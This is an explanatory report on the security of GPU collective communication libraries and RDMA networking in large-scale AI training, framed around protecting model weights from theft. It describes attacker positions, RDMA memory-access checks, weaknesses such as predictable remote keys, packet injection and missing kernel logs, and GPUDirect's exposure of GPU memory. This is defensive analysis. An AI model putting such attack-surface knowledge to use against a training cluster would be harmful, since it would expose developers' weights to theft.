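# The security of collective communication libraries and RDMA networking in large-scale AI training

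## What training sends between machines and the software that carries it

Companies train large AI models on clusters of graphics processors (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations in parallel. A model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that training adjusts gradually. A cluster may hold thousands of machines, whose GPUs exchange data over a network throughout training. Collective communication libraries organise this exchange. The best known are NVIDIA's NCCL and AMD's RCCL, which derives from NCCL. Remote direct memory access (RDMA) speeds up the exchange by letting a network card read or write another machine's memory without that machine's processor handling the data.

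Engineers designed this software for speed, and it works very close to the memory that holds the model's weights. A thief who obtains the weights can run the model without its developer's restrictions or monitoring, which is why the US research organisation RAND (2024) treats protecting them as a possible matter of national security. One response to concerns about the software is that training needs it, and that performance demands rule out isolating it or making it smaller. Whether this is right depends first on what training has to send between machines.

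### Why GPUs exchange data at every step

In each training step, the model processes a batch of examples, the software measures the error in the output, and a backward calculation produces the gradient, a set of numbers measuring how a small change in each parameter would change the error. An optimiser then uses the gradient to adjust the parameters. Activations are the intermediate results that one layer of the model passes to the next. If the model fitted on one GPU and time did not matter, none of this data would have to leave the GPU.

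Large models do not fit. Lee, Drean and colleagues (2025), in *IOValve*, give the memory needed to fine-tune all of Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, as 3.25 terabytes, which takes more than 40 of NVIDIA's H100 GPUs. Engineers therefore divide the work, and the pieces have to be brought back together by collective operations, data exchanges in which every member of a group of GPUs takes part. Four of them matter here:

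- All-reduce sums a value across all GPUs and gives each of them the result.
- Reduce-scatter computes the same sums but leaves each GPU with only one share of them.
- All-gather collects the shares that the GPUs hold and gives every GPU the whole.
- All-to-all sends a different piece of data from each GPU to each of the others.

Which operation a training run needs depends on how engineers split the model (Song, Zhang and colleagues, *Collective Communication for Distributed LLM Systems*, 2026). In data parallelism, every GPU holds a full copy of the model and works on different examples. The copies must apply the same update or they drift apart, so an all-reduce sums their gradients. A sharded variant saves memory by storing only a slice of the parameters on each GPU. It needs an all-gather to assemble the parameters before the GPUs compute with them, and a reduce-scatter to sum the gradients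 and distribute them afterwards. Tensor parallelism splits the calculation inside a single layer, and an all-reduce combines the partial results before the next layer starts. In mixture-of-experts models, where each token (a fragment of text) goes only to a few specialised sub-networks, an all-to-all carries the tokens to the GPUs that hold those sub-networks. Pipeline parallelism places successive layers on different GPUs and mostly passes activations from one GPU to its neighbour, without a collective operation.

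The sharded variant matters for security because it repeatedly sends the parameters themselves over the network during normal operation. Anyone who can read that traffic can see the weights without breaking into a machine.

The exchange also takes time. Song and colleagues cite measurements on H100 machines in which collective operations took 22 to 47% of each iteration when GPT-3 and Llama 2 models trained with tensor parallelism. For a GPT-3 model with 13 billion parameters, the share ranged from 17 to 43% as the cluster grew from 8 to 32 GPUs. These are small clusters, and tensor parallelism is an unfavourable case. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025), which describes Meta's own library, reports that GPUs often have no other work during tensor-parallel exchanges, whereas data-parallel exchanges move far more data but mostly overlap with computation.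 A network slowdown therefore lengthens training by a smaller percentage. If communication takes 47% of an iteration and none of it overlaps with computation, a protection that makes communication 10% slower adds 4.7% to the iteration. With good overlap, it may add almost nothing.

### Ring all-reduce, worked through

Ring all-reduce sums gradients while giving every GPU the same amount of data to send. This avoids the bottleneck in the simplest method, where all GPUs send their gradients to one GPU, which adds them and returns the result. That GPU's network link limits the speed of the whole operation.

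Suppose three workers in a ring need to add up their numbers position by position. The first holds 1, 2, 3, the second 10, 20, 30, and the third 100, 200, 300, so the sums are 111, 222 and 333. In the first round, each worker sends a number from a different position to the next worker, which adds it to its own number in that position. The first worker sends 1 to the second, making 11; the second sends 20 to the third, making 220; and the third sends 300 to the first, making 303. In the second round, they pass on and add to these partial sums in the same way, which leaves each worker with one finished sum. These two rounds are called a reduce-scatter. In two more rounds, called an all-gather, the workers pass the finished sums around the ring without adding anything, until every worker has all three.

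In general N workers cut their S bytes of data into N segments. Each worker sends one segment in each of N − 1 rounds of summing and N − 1 rounds of copying, so that it sends

2(N − 1) × S/N = 2(N − 1)/N × S bytes.

NCCL follows this scheme. *Demystifying NCCL* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists 2k − 1 steps for k GPUs. Each GPU only receives in the last step, so it sends 2(k − 1) times.

A model with 8 billion parameters, at 2 bytes per gradient, produces 16 GB of gradient data. With 8 workers, each segment is 2 GB and each worker sends 14 segments, or 28 GB. A 400-gigabit-per-second network link carries 50 GB per second, so the exchange takes 0.56 seconds. If one worker collected everything instead, it would have to receive 112 GB, which would take 2.24 seconds, not counting the time to send the results back.

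The factor 2(N − 1)/N never reaches 2, so even with 1,024 workers each sends just under 32 GB, which takes 0.64 seconds. This is why the method suits large clusters. However, the number of rounds grows with N, and every round adds a delay. NCCL also offers a tree-shaped all-reduce. The 0.56 seconds is a lower bound that assumes each worker has a dedicated link running at full speed. Hu and colleagues declined to give a general formula for running time because they judged that too much depends on which GPUs share a machine. A run may have a great many steps, and a defence that halved the usable bandwidth would raise the lower bound from 0.56 to 1.12 seconds at each one.

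### The layers between the framework and the cable

The communication stack is all the software and firmware between the training framework and the network cable. The table runs from the framework down.

| Layer | What it does | Is the source public? |
|---|---|---|
| Training framework, such as PyTorch | It runs the model and calls for a collective operation when one is due. | Yes, for PyTorch |
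| Collective library (NCCL, RCCL) | It breaks each collective operation into sends, receives and sums. | Yes |
| Network plugin | It connects the collective library to one kind of network. | It varies by supplier; NCCL's built-in InfiniBand transport is public |
| Verbs library | It offers programs the commands that RDMA network cards understand. | Yes, on Linux |
| Network card driver | It sets up the card and controls which programs may use it. | Yes, for the common cards, in the Linux kernel |
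| GPU driver | It manages GPU memory and can open it to the network card. | In part: NVIDIA publishes its kernel modules but not its user-space driver libraries |
| Network card firmware | It runs on the card itself and governs how the card handles connections and memory access. | Generally no |

In a typical transfer between machines, PyTorch calls NCCL, and NCCL code running on the GPU places a piece of the gradient in a buffer. NCCL's proxy thread, which runs on the CPU, then uses the verbs interface to tell the network card to send it. Where the hardware supports GPUDirect RDMA, the card reads the buffer directly from GPU memory, and the receiving card writes the data directly into the memory of the receiving GPU. *The Landscape of GPU-Centric Communication* (Unat, Turimbetov and colleagues, 2024) explains that GPUDirect RDMA works by exposing segments of GPU memory on the machine's internal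 PCIe bus.

An outsider can thus inspect much of the upper stack, but not the firmware on the card that performs the memory access. Public source code also gives limited assurance, because its design can still be hard to understand. Hu and colleagues, three of whom work at NVIDIA, wrote their paper because NCCL's internal design remained largely opaque to users even though anyone can download the code.

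### What an attacker gains from a flaw in this code

A trusted computing base is the code and hardware that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold, whether or not anyone has judged them trustworthy. A collective library runs inside the training process and can access the memory that process uses, including the weights. If the guarantee is that the weights stay secret, the library is in the base, and so are the drivers and any firmware that can direct reads of GPU memory, unless some other mechanism confines them.

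Lee and colleagues, two of the four at Microsoft Research, list NCCL among the software a customer must trust when training in the cloud, along with the operating system, GPU drivers, PyTorch and several other layers of open and closed source software. They conclude that users effectively have no basis for trusting the whole, and that it almost certainly contains vulnerabilities. They infer this from the software's size and complexity, not from an audit of NCCL, though the conclusion is hard to disagree with. On size, Nevo writes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that leading AI labs can have codebases of up to billions of lines, but the article linked for that figure is about Google's company-wide repository, not the software that a training run loads.

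A zero-day is a software flaw that an attacker knows about and the maintainers have not yet fixed, so updating promptly does not protect against it. RAND cites its own 2017 study, in which the median zero-day stayed unknown to outsiders for five years after an exploit developer found it. Zero-days sell for between $10,000 and $2.5 million each, so a criminal group might own one or two. States can hold many, partly through their own research and partly through laws such as China's, which requires researchers to report flaws to the state before they tell the vendor. RAND argues that the number matters because an attacker with 50 zero-days can defeat the monitoring software and the second line of defence as well as the first.

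Widely used code, such as NCCL and the common RDMA drivers, is more valuable to such an attacker, who can use a single flaw against every organisation that runs the same software. But a training cluster does not normally expose its collective library to the internet, so a flaw in NCCL is mostly useful to someone who already has access to the cluster or can tamper with the software before it gets there. The communication stack is also only one way to reach the weights. RAND lists 38 kinds of attack, including bribery and burglary, and warns that strength against one does not make up for weakness against another.

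Security Level 5 (SL5), the highest of RAND's five grades of protection for model weights, describes a system that could plausibly thwart most top-priority operations by the most capable states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), likens such an operation to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice at frontier AI organisations does not reach it. Even for SL4, the level below, RAND calls for reducing the exposed code until people can review and harden all the security-critical code in it, often by hand. A large communication stack with access to the weights is hard to reconcile with that requirement.

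### Four attackers

Whether a given defence is any use depends on where the attacker stands. Four positions cover most of the research on this software.

- Someone reading the network has tapped a cable or taken over a switch, and sees the data that passes. Lee and colleagues give the example of a rogue cloud employee who installs monitoring software on a switch. Encryption is the obvious remedy.
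- Another machine on the same network can also send packets of its own to the network cards of the training machines. It may belong to another customer, or be a machine in the cluster that an intruder has taken over.
- Another user on the same machine has an ordinary account, container or virtual machine there, and shares the network card and its driver with the training job. Such a user looks for a flaw that yields more access than the account allows.
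- Someone who controls the host's software commands the operating system or the hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines. Ordinary permissions mean nothing to this attacker. What remains is protection in hardware, such as a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area whose contents the host's operating system and hypervisor cannot read.

A measure that stops one kind of attacker may not stop another. Encryption on the cable does not stop someone who controls the host and can read the data before the network card encrypts it. A malicious change to an NCCL release is harder to classify, because it gives the attacker control of some of the host's software, inside the training process, while the operating system may be uncompromised.

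### The function and the implementation

The claim that training cannot drop this code conflates whether training needs GPUs to exchange gradients, parameters and activations with whether it needs the current implementations of that exchange. Those implementations are NCCL or RCCL and the current verbs libraries, drivers and firmware.

There is a strong case that training any model too large for one GPU requires collective communication, because the partial results are useless until something combines them. How often the GPUs must exchange data, and how much, is less settled. An all-reduce at every step follows from one way of dividing the work and is not inherent to training.

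There is already evidence that one layer of the implementation, the communication library, can change. Meta found NCCL inadequate at the scale of its Llama 4 models, so it built NCCLX, a library based on NCCL with a new transport layer, for clusters of more than 100,000 GPUs. Si and colleagues report that NCCLX shortened training steps by up to 12%. *An Efficient, Reliable and Observable Collective Communication Library* (2025) describes VCCL, which increased training throughput by up to 5.28% over NCCL. A company that builds and operates GPU clusters has used VCCL in production for several months. Both performance figures come from the libraries' developers, but they suggest that training does not need NCCL exactly as NVIDIA ships it to perform well.

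They are much weaker evidence that the stack could be smaller or safer. Both teams wanted speed and reliability, and neither set out to reduce what an attacker could reach. Meta's NCCLX adds a new transport but keeps the original NCCL code as an alternative path, and its traffic between machines still depends on RDMA drivers and network card firmware.

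## Taking the operating system out of network transfers, 1990s to 2014

The RDMA drivers and network card firmware beneath NCCL, RCCL and Meta's NCCLX follow a design from the 1990s. In most earlier systems, every network message went through the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the machine and keeps programs apart. To send a message, a program made a system call, which switched the processor into the kernel. The kernel copied the data into its own buffers and handed it to the network card. When a message arrived, the card interrupted the processor, and the kernel identified the receiving program and copied the data again. The kernel could therefore inspect, refuse or log every message, but the program had to wait while the kernel worked.

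### What a message cost

*ATM and Fast Ethernet Network Interfaces for User-level Communication* (Welsh, Basu and von Eicken, 1997) timed these stages on personal computers with 120 MHz Pentium processors and 100-megabit Ethernet. Entering and leaving the kernel took about 0.9 microseconds (µs), using a stripped-down entry that is faster than a full system call. On the receiving side, the kernel's interrupt routine started about 2 µs after the data reached memory. Copying then added 1.42 µs for every 100 bytes, or roughly 21 µs for a full 1,500-byte packet.

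Copying a large packet therefore took far longer than switching into the kernel, while for a small packet the fixed overheads mattered most. Welsh and colleagues cared about small messages because parallel programs use them to synchronise, and because most messages in network file systems were under 200 bytes. They measured a kernel path that they had already cut to the minimum, so their results understate the overhead of an ordinary kernel, which also ran the layers of a general network protocol.

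### U-Net and the Virtual Interface Architecture

Basu, Buch, Vogels and von Eicken at Cornell University presented U-Net in December 1995. It gave each program an endpoint with a buffer area for message data, a send queue, a receive queue and a queue of free buffers. A program wrote its message into the buffer area and put a short description of it, called a descriptor, on the send queue. The network card found the descriptor and sent the data without a call to the kernel, a technique known as kernel bypass.

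In U-Net, the kernel still controlled the set-up. When a program asked for a channel to another machine, the operating system checked whether the program was allowed to use it, then registered a tag for the channel with the network card. The card used the tag on each incoming packet to choose the endpoint, and the processor's virtual memory system stopped programs from touching each other's queues. This kept programs separate, but the kernel made its decision only once per connection and the card applied it to every message.

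According to Welsh and colleagues, a competing system called ParaStation spent about 2.5 µs of processor time on sending or receiving a 4-byte message, but it used special hardware and didn't protect programs from one another. Princeton's SHRIMP project kept that protection by linking memory pages on two machines through custom cards. *Virtual Memory Mapped Network Interface for the SHRIMP Multicomputer* describes reducing the work of passing a message to a few instructions.

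The original U-Net ran over ATM, a network technology of the time, and a round trip between machines took 65 µs. The 1997 comparison is more useful for judging kernel bypass because the Ethernet card had no processor that could run U-Net, so the kernel had to take part in every transfer.

| 40-byte message | U-Net over ATM | U-Net over Fast Ethernet |
|---|---|---|
| What handles each send | Firmware on the card | The kernel |
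| Main processor time per send | 1.5 µs | 4.2 µs |
| Total time spent on the send | About 11.5 µs | 5.4 µs |
| Round trip | 89 µs | 57 to 91 µs, depending on the hub or switch |

The version that used the kernel was often as fast as the one that bypassed it, or faster. The ATM card's processor ran at 25 MHz, and the main processor did the same work in less time, even counting the time it took to enter the kernel. Bypass did save time on the main processor, so a program could compute while the card sent its data. The card could also put incoming data directly into the right buffer, which avoided a time-consuming copy.

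Ethernet was faster in some benchmarks on eight machines, and ATM in others. A sorting program that sent two values per message took 1.08 seconds over Ethernet and 1.69 over ATM, while a version that sent bulk messages took 3.22 seconds over Ethernet and 2.93 over ATM. The comparison is only rough because the two clusters had different processors, but it suggests that sending data through the kernel need not be slow if the kernel does very little work.

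Industry nevertheless adopted bypass. Compaq, Intel and Microsoft completed version 1.0 of the Virtual Interface Architecture (VIA) in December 1997, with contributions from more than 100 companies, according to Microsoft (1997). Vogels, a designer of U-Net, recalls in *Back-to-Basics Weekend Reading* (All Things Distributed, 2013) that U-Net heavily influenced the standard. He is assessing his own work, but the resemblance is plain. Dunning, Regnier and colleagues (1998), in *The Virtual Interface Architecture*, put the system overhead of sending and receiving at less than 10 µs when VIA is implemented in silicon.

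VIA made memory registration a general rule. *VI / TCP (Internet VI)* (DiCecco, Williams and colleagues, 2000) describes how a program opens a handle to the card's driver, registers all the memory it will use for transfers, and then identifies that memory by further handles. A component that Intel (1998) calls the kernel agent registers the memory and manages the connections.

InfiniBand, a complete network with its own cards, cables and switches, followed in 2000. insideHPC's *What is the Virtual Interface Architecture?* (2006) calls VIA the basis for InfiniBand and for iWARP, which carries RDMA over the ordinary internet protocol TCP. *RDMA Protocol Specification* (Recio, 2007) likewise presents iWARP's RDMA protocol as a way to remove copies while preserving memory protection.

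The InfiniBand standard describes the operations a card must offer, called "verbs", and leaves the names of the functions to software suppliers. The names in the Linux verbs library closely match those in Intel's VIA guide.

| Step | VIA call | Linux verbs call | Does the Linux kernel take part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the card | VipOpenNic | ibv_open_device | Yes |
| Create a protection domain | VipCreatePtag | ibv_alloc_pd | Yes |
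| Register memory | VipRegisterMem | ibv_reg_mr | Yes |
| Create the queues | VipCreateVi | ibv_create_qp | Yes |
| Connect | VipConnectRequest | ibv_modify_qp | Yes |
| Post a transfer | VipPostSend | ibv_post_send | No |
| Collect the result | VipCQDone | ibv_poll_cq | No |

### One RDMA write from start to finish

Suppose a program on machine A needs to write 1 MB of data to machine B's memory. Both machines carry out the first five steps below, and only A carries out the rest.

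1. The program opens the device. The Linux kernel checks whether the program may use the card, and gives it access to a small set of the card's registers.
2. It creates a protection domain, a group of queue pairs and memory regions that may work together. The card refuses to combine a queue pair from one domain with memory from another.
3. It registers a memory region. The kernel confirms that the program owns the memory and pins it, meaning that the memory must stay at the same physical location. Without pinning, the kernel could give that location to another program while the card was still writing there. The driver then loads the location and the permissions into tables that the card uses.
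4. Registration produces two 32-bit numbers. The local key lets the program's own card use the region, and the remote key lets other machines reach it, provided that the program asked for remote access when it registered the memory.
5. The program creates a queue pair and connects it. The two machines tell each other their queue pair numbers and starting packet numbers, and B also gives A the address and remote key of its region. The kernel then moves each queue pair through a series of states until it is ready to send and receive.
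6. A's program posts a work request. It writes into the send queue the location and size of its own data, the local key, and the address and remote key on B.
7. It rings the doorbell by writing to one of the card registers from the first step. This tells the card that work is waiting. The card reads the request, fetches the data from A's memory and sends it in packets.
8. B's card writes the data into B's memory and acknowledges it. A's card then puts an entry on a completion queue, where A's program finds it by looking repeatedly.

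A's kernel does not detect steps 6 to 8, and B's kernel does not detect the write's arrival. B's program does not detect it either, unless A sends a notice or the program checks the memory. *Bedrock*, by Xing, Hsu and colleagues, calls such operations one-sided. In a two-sided send, the receiving program has to supply a buffer for each message, so it at least detects that a message has arrived. Both kinds of transfer bypass the kernel.

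*Noisy Neighbor* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2025) divides the interface into control verbs, which create and configure these objects, and data verbs, which move bytes. The kernel handles only the control verbs. It can refuse to register memory or create a queue pair, and it can later destroy either one, but it cannot approve or refuse individual writes.

In a draft from the same period, *Incorporating Memory Management into User-Level Network Interfaces*, Welsh, Basu and von Eicken objected that a fixed pinned area forced programs to copy data into and out of it, and did not suit machines running many processes. RDMA programs avoid those copies by registering the memory that already holds their data, but the card then needs a map of far more memory. Kim and colleagues describe two tables on NVIDIA's BlueField-3, one that translates addresses and one that holds access permissions. Both now help protect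 each program's memory from other programs.

### What the receiving card checks

No software on B examines the write, so B's network card must accept or reject it. These are the main checks under the InfiniBand rules for a reliable connection, the type that acknowledges and resends packets.

| What the card checks | Field and size | What happens if the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the packet arrived undamaged | Checksum, 32 bits | The card drops it. |
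| Whether both ends belong to the same partition | Partition key, 16 bits | The card drops it. |
| Whether the connection exists | Queue pair number, 24 bits | The card drops it. |
| Whether this packet is the next one due | Packet sequence number, 24 bits | The card ignores the data in a repeated packet, and asks for a resend if one is missing. |
| Whether the memory region exists and belongs to the queue pair's protection domain | Remote key, 32 bits | The card refuses the request and the connection stops. |
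| Whether the write stays inside the region | Address, 64 bits, and length, 32 bits | The card refuses the request and the connection stops. |
| Whether the region and the queue pair allow writing | Operation code, 8 bits | The card refuses the request and the connection stops. |

Xing and colleagues write that a card drops a request with a wrong queue pair number, key or address without notifying the receiving application. On a reliable connection, however, the card returns an error to the sender when it refuses a memory access, and the sender's program has to reset the queue pair before using it again. This is sensible for catching bugs, but it lets a single bad packet end a connection if the card treats the packet as part of that connection.

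*RoCE BALBOA* (Heer, Ramhorst and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source RDMA card, built on a reprogrammable chip, that performs the packet checks in hardware. The card removes the outer headers from each packet, reads the operation code, queue pair number and sequence number, and compares them with a table that holds the state of each connection. It then forwards or drops the packet depending on the result. A later stage turns the address in the request into a command to write to memory. The table holds 500 connections by default, and the pipeline keeps up with a 100-gigabit link. Checking every packet at network speed is therefore practical, as long as the check is a simple comparison and the chip has quick access to the table.

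The checks are also limited. The card checks that the remote key is correct, but not who sent it. The sequence number puts packets in order, and the checksum detects accidental damage. Neither uses a secret, and the headers are unencrypted. Researchers later found that many cards also issued predictable keys and that attackers could insert packets into other people's connections, as a later section describes.

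When a write needs several packets, only the first carries the memory address, remote key and length. The 1 MB write above takes 256 packets of 4,096 bytes, so the card can check the remote key only on the first. It accepts the other 255 based on the queue pair number, the sequence number and the state it has stored for the request.

Memory windows offer finer control by opening only part of a region to a single queue pair. But Xing and colleagues examined 13 publicly available RDMA systems and found that none used them. Their sample consisted mostly of research systems and storage software, so it does not settle whether training software uses memory windows, but it does show that a protection's presence in the standard is poor evidence that systems use it.

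Tsai and Zhang (2019), in *A Double-Edged Sword*, point out that permission checks and address translation moved from software to hardware, which is much harder to change. An administrator can add a rule to a kernel firewall in minutes, but can usually apply the same rule on an RDMA card only if the supplier built in support for it. Memory separation between programs survived the move to the card in a recognisable form, but the general ability to filter and record individual transfers did not. Heer and colleagues write that bypassing the operating system also bypasses all its security features and access controls.

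If an intruder on A reads weights from B by RDMA, B's kernel has no log entry of the read for investigators to find after the break-in. Tsai and Zhang regard this lack of accountability as a fundamental threat, because the receiving side has no software that could identify the sender. The machines in a training job trust each other, so an intruder who takes over one of them gains the trust of the rest.

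### Carrying the transport over Ethernet

InfiniBand needs its own switches, but most data centres run on Ethernet. RoCE (RDMA over Converged Ethernet) carries InfiniBand's transport protocol over these existing networks. The InfiniBand Trade Association published the first version in 2010 and the second in 2014.

RoCE v1 places an InfiniBand packet, with InfiniBand's own network header, directly inside an Ethernet frame. Ordinary routers forward traffic by IP address and cannot handle such a frame, so it has to stay within one Ethernet segment. RoCE v2 replaces the InfiniBand network header with IP and UDP headers, so routers can carry the packet across a whole data centre. UDP port 4791 marks the packet as RDMA. Xing and colleagues call RoCE v2 the technology of choice for large cloud deployments, and Heer and colleagues cite a figure of up to 70% for RDMA's share of cloud network traffic.

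Both versions leave the inner part of the packet unchanged, including queue pair numbers, sequence numbers, remote keys, addresses and the InfiniBand checksum. They also keep protection domains and memory regions, which exist only on the machines at each end. A program written for the verbs interface needs little or no change, but it still has the weaknesses of those checks, on a network where many more machines may be able to send it packets.

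RoCE packets keep InfiniBand's 16-bit partition key, but the key usually doesn't isolate traffic on Ethernet. On InfiniBand, a central program called the subnet manager assigns partition keys to each port. Fifteen bits identify the partition, and the last bit distinguishes full members, which can communicate with every member of the partition, from limited members, which can communicate only with full members. Network cards drop packets from other partitions, and switches can too. Ethernet has no subnet manager to assign the keys, and RoCE cards normally all use the same default key. Operators therefore have to divide the network by other means, such as virtual networks (VLANs) and filters in the switches.

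RoCE also lacks InfiniBand's method of preventing congestion. An InfiniBand link sends a packet only when the other end has room for it, whereas a plain Ethernet switch drops packets it has no room for. RoCE operators usually configure switches to pause the sender or mark packets when queues grow.

InfiniBand is still not secure against a determined intruder, because partition keys are not secret and anyone who takes over the subnet manager can reassign the partitions. But the partitions do separate customers or jobs, and an operator who wants to keep that separation after moving to RoCE has to rebuild it in the Ethernet configuration.

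### Why the kernel is hard to put back

The usual argument against returning the kernel to the transfer is speed. A 4,096-byte packet contains 32,768 bits, so on a 400-gigabit link it takes

32,768 / 400,000,000,000 seconds ≈ 82 nanoseconds (ns),

leaving aside the headers. A busy card therefore handles about 12 million such packets a second.

In 1997, a full 1,500-byte packet took 120 µs on the Ethernet that Welsh and colleagues used, and their whole kernel path for a send took 4.2 µs, or 3.5% of that. A modern link is 4,000 times as fast, but processor speeds have grown far less. The 4.2 µs correspond to about 500 clock cycles at 120 MHz, which would take about 168 ns at 3 GHz, a typical server speed today. A modern link can send two packets in that time. Entering and leaving the kernel alone, at about 108 cycles, would take 36 ns.

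These conversions are rough and probably underestimate the kernel's overhead. Memory access has sped up less than processors have, a full system call does more than the stripped-down version of 1997, and since 2018 kernels have done extra work at each entry to block attacks such as Meltdown. Even the low estimate is too high for a single processor core to make a kernel call for every packet.

But a program posts work requests rather than packets, and the card divides each request into packets. A kernel that checked work requests would have to act once per request, however many packets followed. The table applies the 168 ns estimate to requests of different sizes, counting 1 KB as 1,024 bytes.

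| Size of work request | Packets | Time on a 400 Gb/s link | Kernel time compared with link time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 KB | 1 | 82 ns | 205% |
| 64 KB | 16 | 1.3 µs | 13% |
| 1 MB | 256 | 21 µs | 0.8% |

Even if a modern kernel took five times as long as the estimate, checking a 1 MB request would take only 4% as long as sending it over the link. The processor can also check one request while the card sends the previous one, so some of the checking may not lengthen the transfer. In the earlier example of an 8-billion-parameter model, each of 1,024 workers sends just under 32 GB of gradients. Split into 1 MB pieces, that is about 30,500 requests, which would take an estimated 5 milliseconds of kernel time and 0.64 seconds on the link.

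The speed argument is thus strong for small transfers and weak for large ones, and training involves both. Gradient exchanges move data in bulk, but an all-to-all in a mixture-of-experts model may send a small amount to each of many GPUs, and the next calculation cannot begin until that data arrives. Delays in these small messages could add up. The actual size of each request depends on how the collective library divides its data.

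The kernel can also check transfers without copying the data. In the 1997 Ethernet design, it checked each send and then pointed the card to the program's own buffer, so the data still moved directly. Copying everything would be much harder to accept at today's link speeds. A 400-gigabit link carries 50 GB per second, and a copy both reads and writes each byte, so copying its data would use 100 GB per second of memory bandwidth. Eight links, one for each GPU in a common type of server, would use 800 GB per second, more than the main memory of many servers can supply.

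Checking transfers is harder on the receiving side. A's kernel can examine a work request because A's program has to post it. B's program posts nothing for a one-sided write, so B's kernel has no request to examine, and the first sign of the write is a stream of packets 82 ns apart. A check on A could stop a faulty or malicious program there, but an attacker who controls A's kernel would remove it. B would then depend on its own network card again, unless something else in the path, such as a switch or a programmable card, examined the packets first. Several research groups have since built systems that do this.

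## Connecting GPU memory directly to the network, 2010 to 2018

Early RDMA cards could read and write main memory without going through the kernel, but they could not reach the memory on a GPU, where a training job keeps its weights and gradients. Software had to copy the data into main memory first, a step called staging. GPUDirect RDMA removed that step by letting the network card read and write GPU memory over PCIe, the bus that connects a machine's processors, GPUs, network cards and drives. To make this fast, operators usually turn off hardware protections that limit which memory a device can reach.

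### Counting the copies

Originally, the GPU and the network card each had a pinned buffer in main memory. The GPU copied its data into its own buffer and, as Unat and colleagues describe, the CPU then copied it into the card's buffer to be sent. The receiving machine did the same in reverse, so a message between two GPUs took four copies. In 2010 NVIDIA's GPUDirect 1.0 let the two devices share a buffer, which left one copy on each machine. GPUDirect RDMA followed in 2012 with version 5.0 of CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for GPU programming, and removed the remaining copies.

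AMD's equivalent is ROCm RDMA. *Evaluating Modern GPU Interconnect* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2019) uses its earlier name, ROCn-RDMA. MVAPICH, a communication library from Ohio State University, uses ROCm RDMA to transfer data between AMD GPUs and InfiniBand cards.

The direct path helped small messages most. NVIDIA's *Benchmarking GPUDirect RDMA on Modern Server Platforms* (2014) gives a delay between two GPUs of 1.9 µs on the direct path and about 17 µs with staging. The staging figure is an estimate that adds two 8 µs copies to a network delay of 1.3 µs. *A heterogeneous many-core platform for experiments on scalable custom interconnects* (2013) reports delays of 8.2 µs on the direct path and 16.8 µs with staging for APEnet+, an experimental network card. Panda's *MVAPICH2-GDR* (2015) reports 2.18 µs for a direct transfer through the MVAPICH library.

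For large messages, the result depended on where the GPU and the network card were in the machine. NVIDIA's 2014 tests used servers with Intel's Ivy Bridge processors.

| Path between GPU and network card | Direct transfer speed |
|---|---|
| Through a PCIe switch only | About 7 GB/s |
| Through one CPU | 3.7 GB/s |
| Through two CPUs, card reading from the GPU | 1.1 GB/s |
| Through two CPUs, card writing to the GPU | 0.25 GB/s |
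| For comparison: main memory to main memory | 12.3 GB/s |

NVIDIA suspected that the CPU's PCIe interface allowed too few requests to be in progress at once. It calculated that the direct path on Ivy Bridge was faster than staging only for messages up to 400 to 500 KB. On APEnet+ the limit was 32 KB. Panda's library therefore combined direct transfers with staging.

Training moves most gradients in bulk, so in 2014 it could benefit much from the direct path only if the GPU and the network card shared a PCIe switch, a chip that connects several devices to one CPU port. This arrangement has since become common. In NVIDIA's published map of a server with eight H200 GPUs, every GPU shares a switch with an InfiniBand card.

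Faster links have also made staging more demanding. For eight 400-gigabit links, staging would use 800 GB/s of memory bandwidth, the same as the kernel copies discussed earlier, or 1,600 GB/s if the links send and receive at full speed, which is more than most servers have. This demand for bandwidth is a stronger argument for the direct path today than the 2014 measurements, although few jobs keep all their links fully loaded all the time.

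### How the card obtains GPU addresses

Each PCIe device has one or more address ranges, known as BARs after the base address registers that define them. Other devices can read and write these addresses as they do main memory. GPUDirect RDMA makes part of the GPU's memory appear in such a range. According to NVIDIA's *GPUDirect RDMA* (2026), the smallest such range on the first supported GPUs was 256 MB, with 32 MB reserved for internal use. Some data-centre GPUs have ranges of 16 GB or more.

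A program registers GPU memory much as it registers main memory, but the kernel has extra work to do:

1. The program passes the GPU address to the verbs library, which passes it to the RDMA driver in the kernel.
2. Linux's ordinary pinning function handles only main memory, so a connecting module sends the request to NVIDIA's GPU driver.
3. The GPU driver checks that the calling process owns the memory, then pins it and makes it visible in the BAR, in units of 64 KB.
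4. The GPU driver returns the PCIe addresses, and the RDMA driver loads them into the network card's translation table.
5. The program receives a memory region that, as Li and colleagues note, looks like one in ordinary main memory.

The CPU then posts transfers as before, though later software lets the GPU start them itself.

NVIDIA introduced the ownership check in CUDA 6.0. Before that, a program had to present two numbers, called tokens, and anyone who knew them could map the memory. One token was a random 64-bit number, to prevent guessing. NVIDIA now discourages tokens but still supports them.

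The kernel module that connects GPU memory to the network card was at first nv_peer_mem, a separate download from the card maker Mellanox. Since CUDA 11.4, NVIDIA has shipped its own version, nvidia-peermem, with the GPU driver. It needs either a patched kernel or NVIDIA's RDMA driver package. A newer alternative is dma-buf, a general Linux mechanism for sharing buffers between drivers. According to NVIDIA's *GPU troubleshooting*, NCCL uses dma-buf automatically on recent kernels with the open-source GPU driver, which makes nvidia-peermem unnecessary. This removes a special-purpose module from the kernel, but the network card can still reach the same GPU memory.

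When a program frees its GPU memory or exits, the network card must lose access to that memory, or it could go on using memory that now belongs to another program. The GPU driver therefore calls a function in the RDMA driver, which must wait for unfinished transfers and delete the addresses. NVIDIA reports a timing bug in this step, in driver branches R515 to R535, that could make the kernel follow a null pointer, which normally crashes the machine.

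Speed also affects how long the card keeps its access to GPU memory. Pinning the memory can take milliseconds, and a 400-gigabit link can send about 50 MB in one millisecond. NVIDIA therefore advises developers to leave memory pinned after a transfer and reuse it. The card may then have access to a buffer for the whole job, even between transfers.

### What the IOMMU and Access Control Services protect

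A PCIe device can read or write any address in main memory unless the IOMMU, a unit in the CPU that Intel calls VT-d, restricts it. The kernel gives the IOMMU a table of permitted addresses for each device. The IOMMU uses this table to translate the address in every request, and blocks requests for addresses that have no entry. A network card with malicious firmware can then reach only the memory that the kernel has opened to it.

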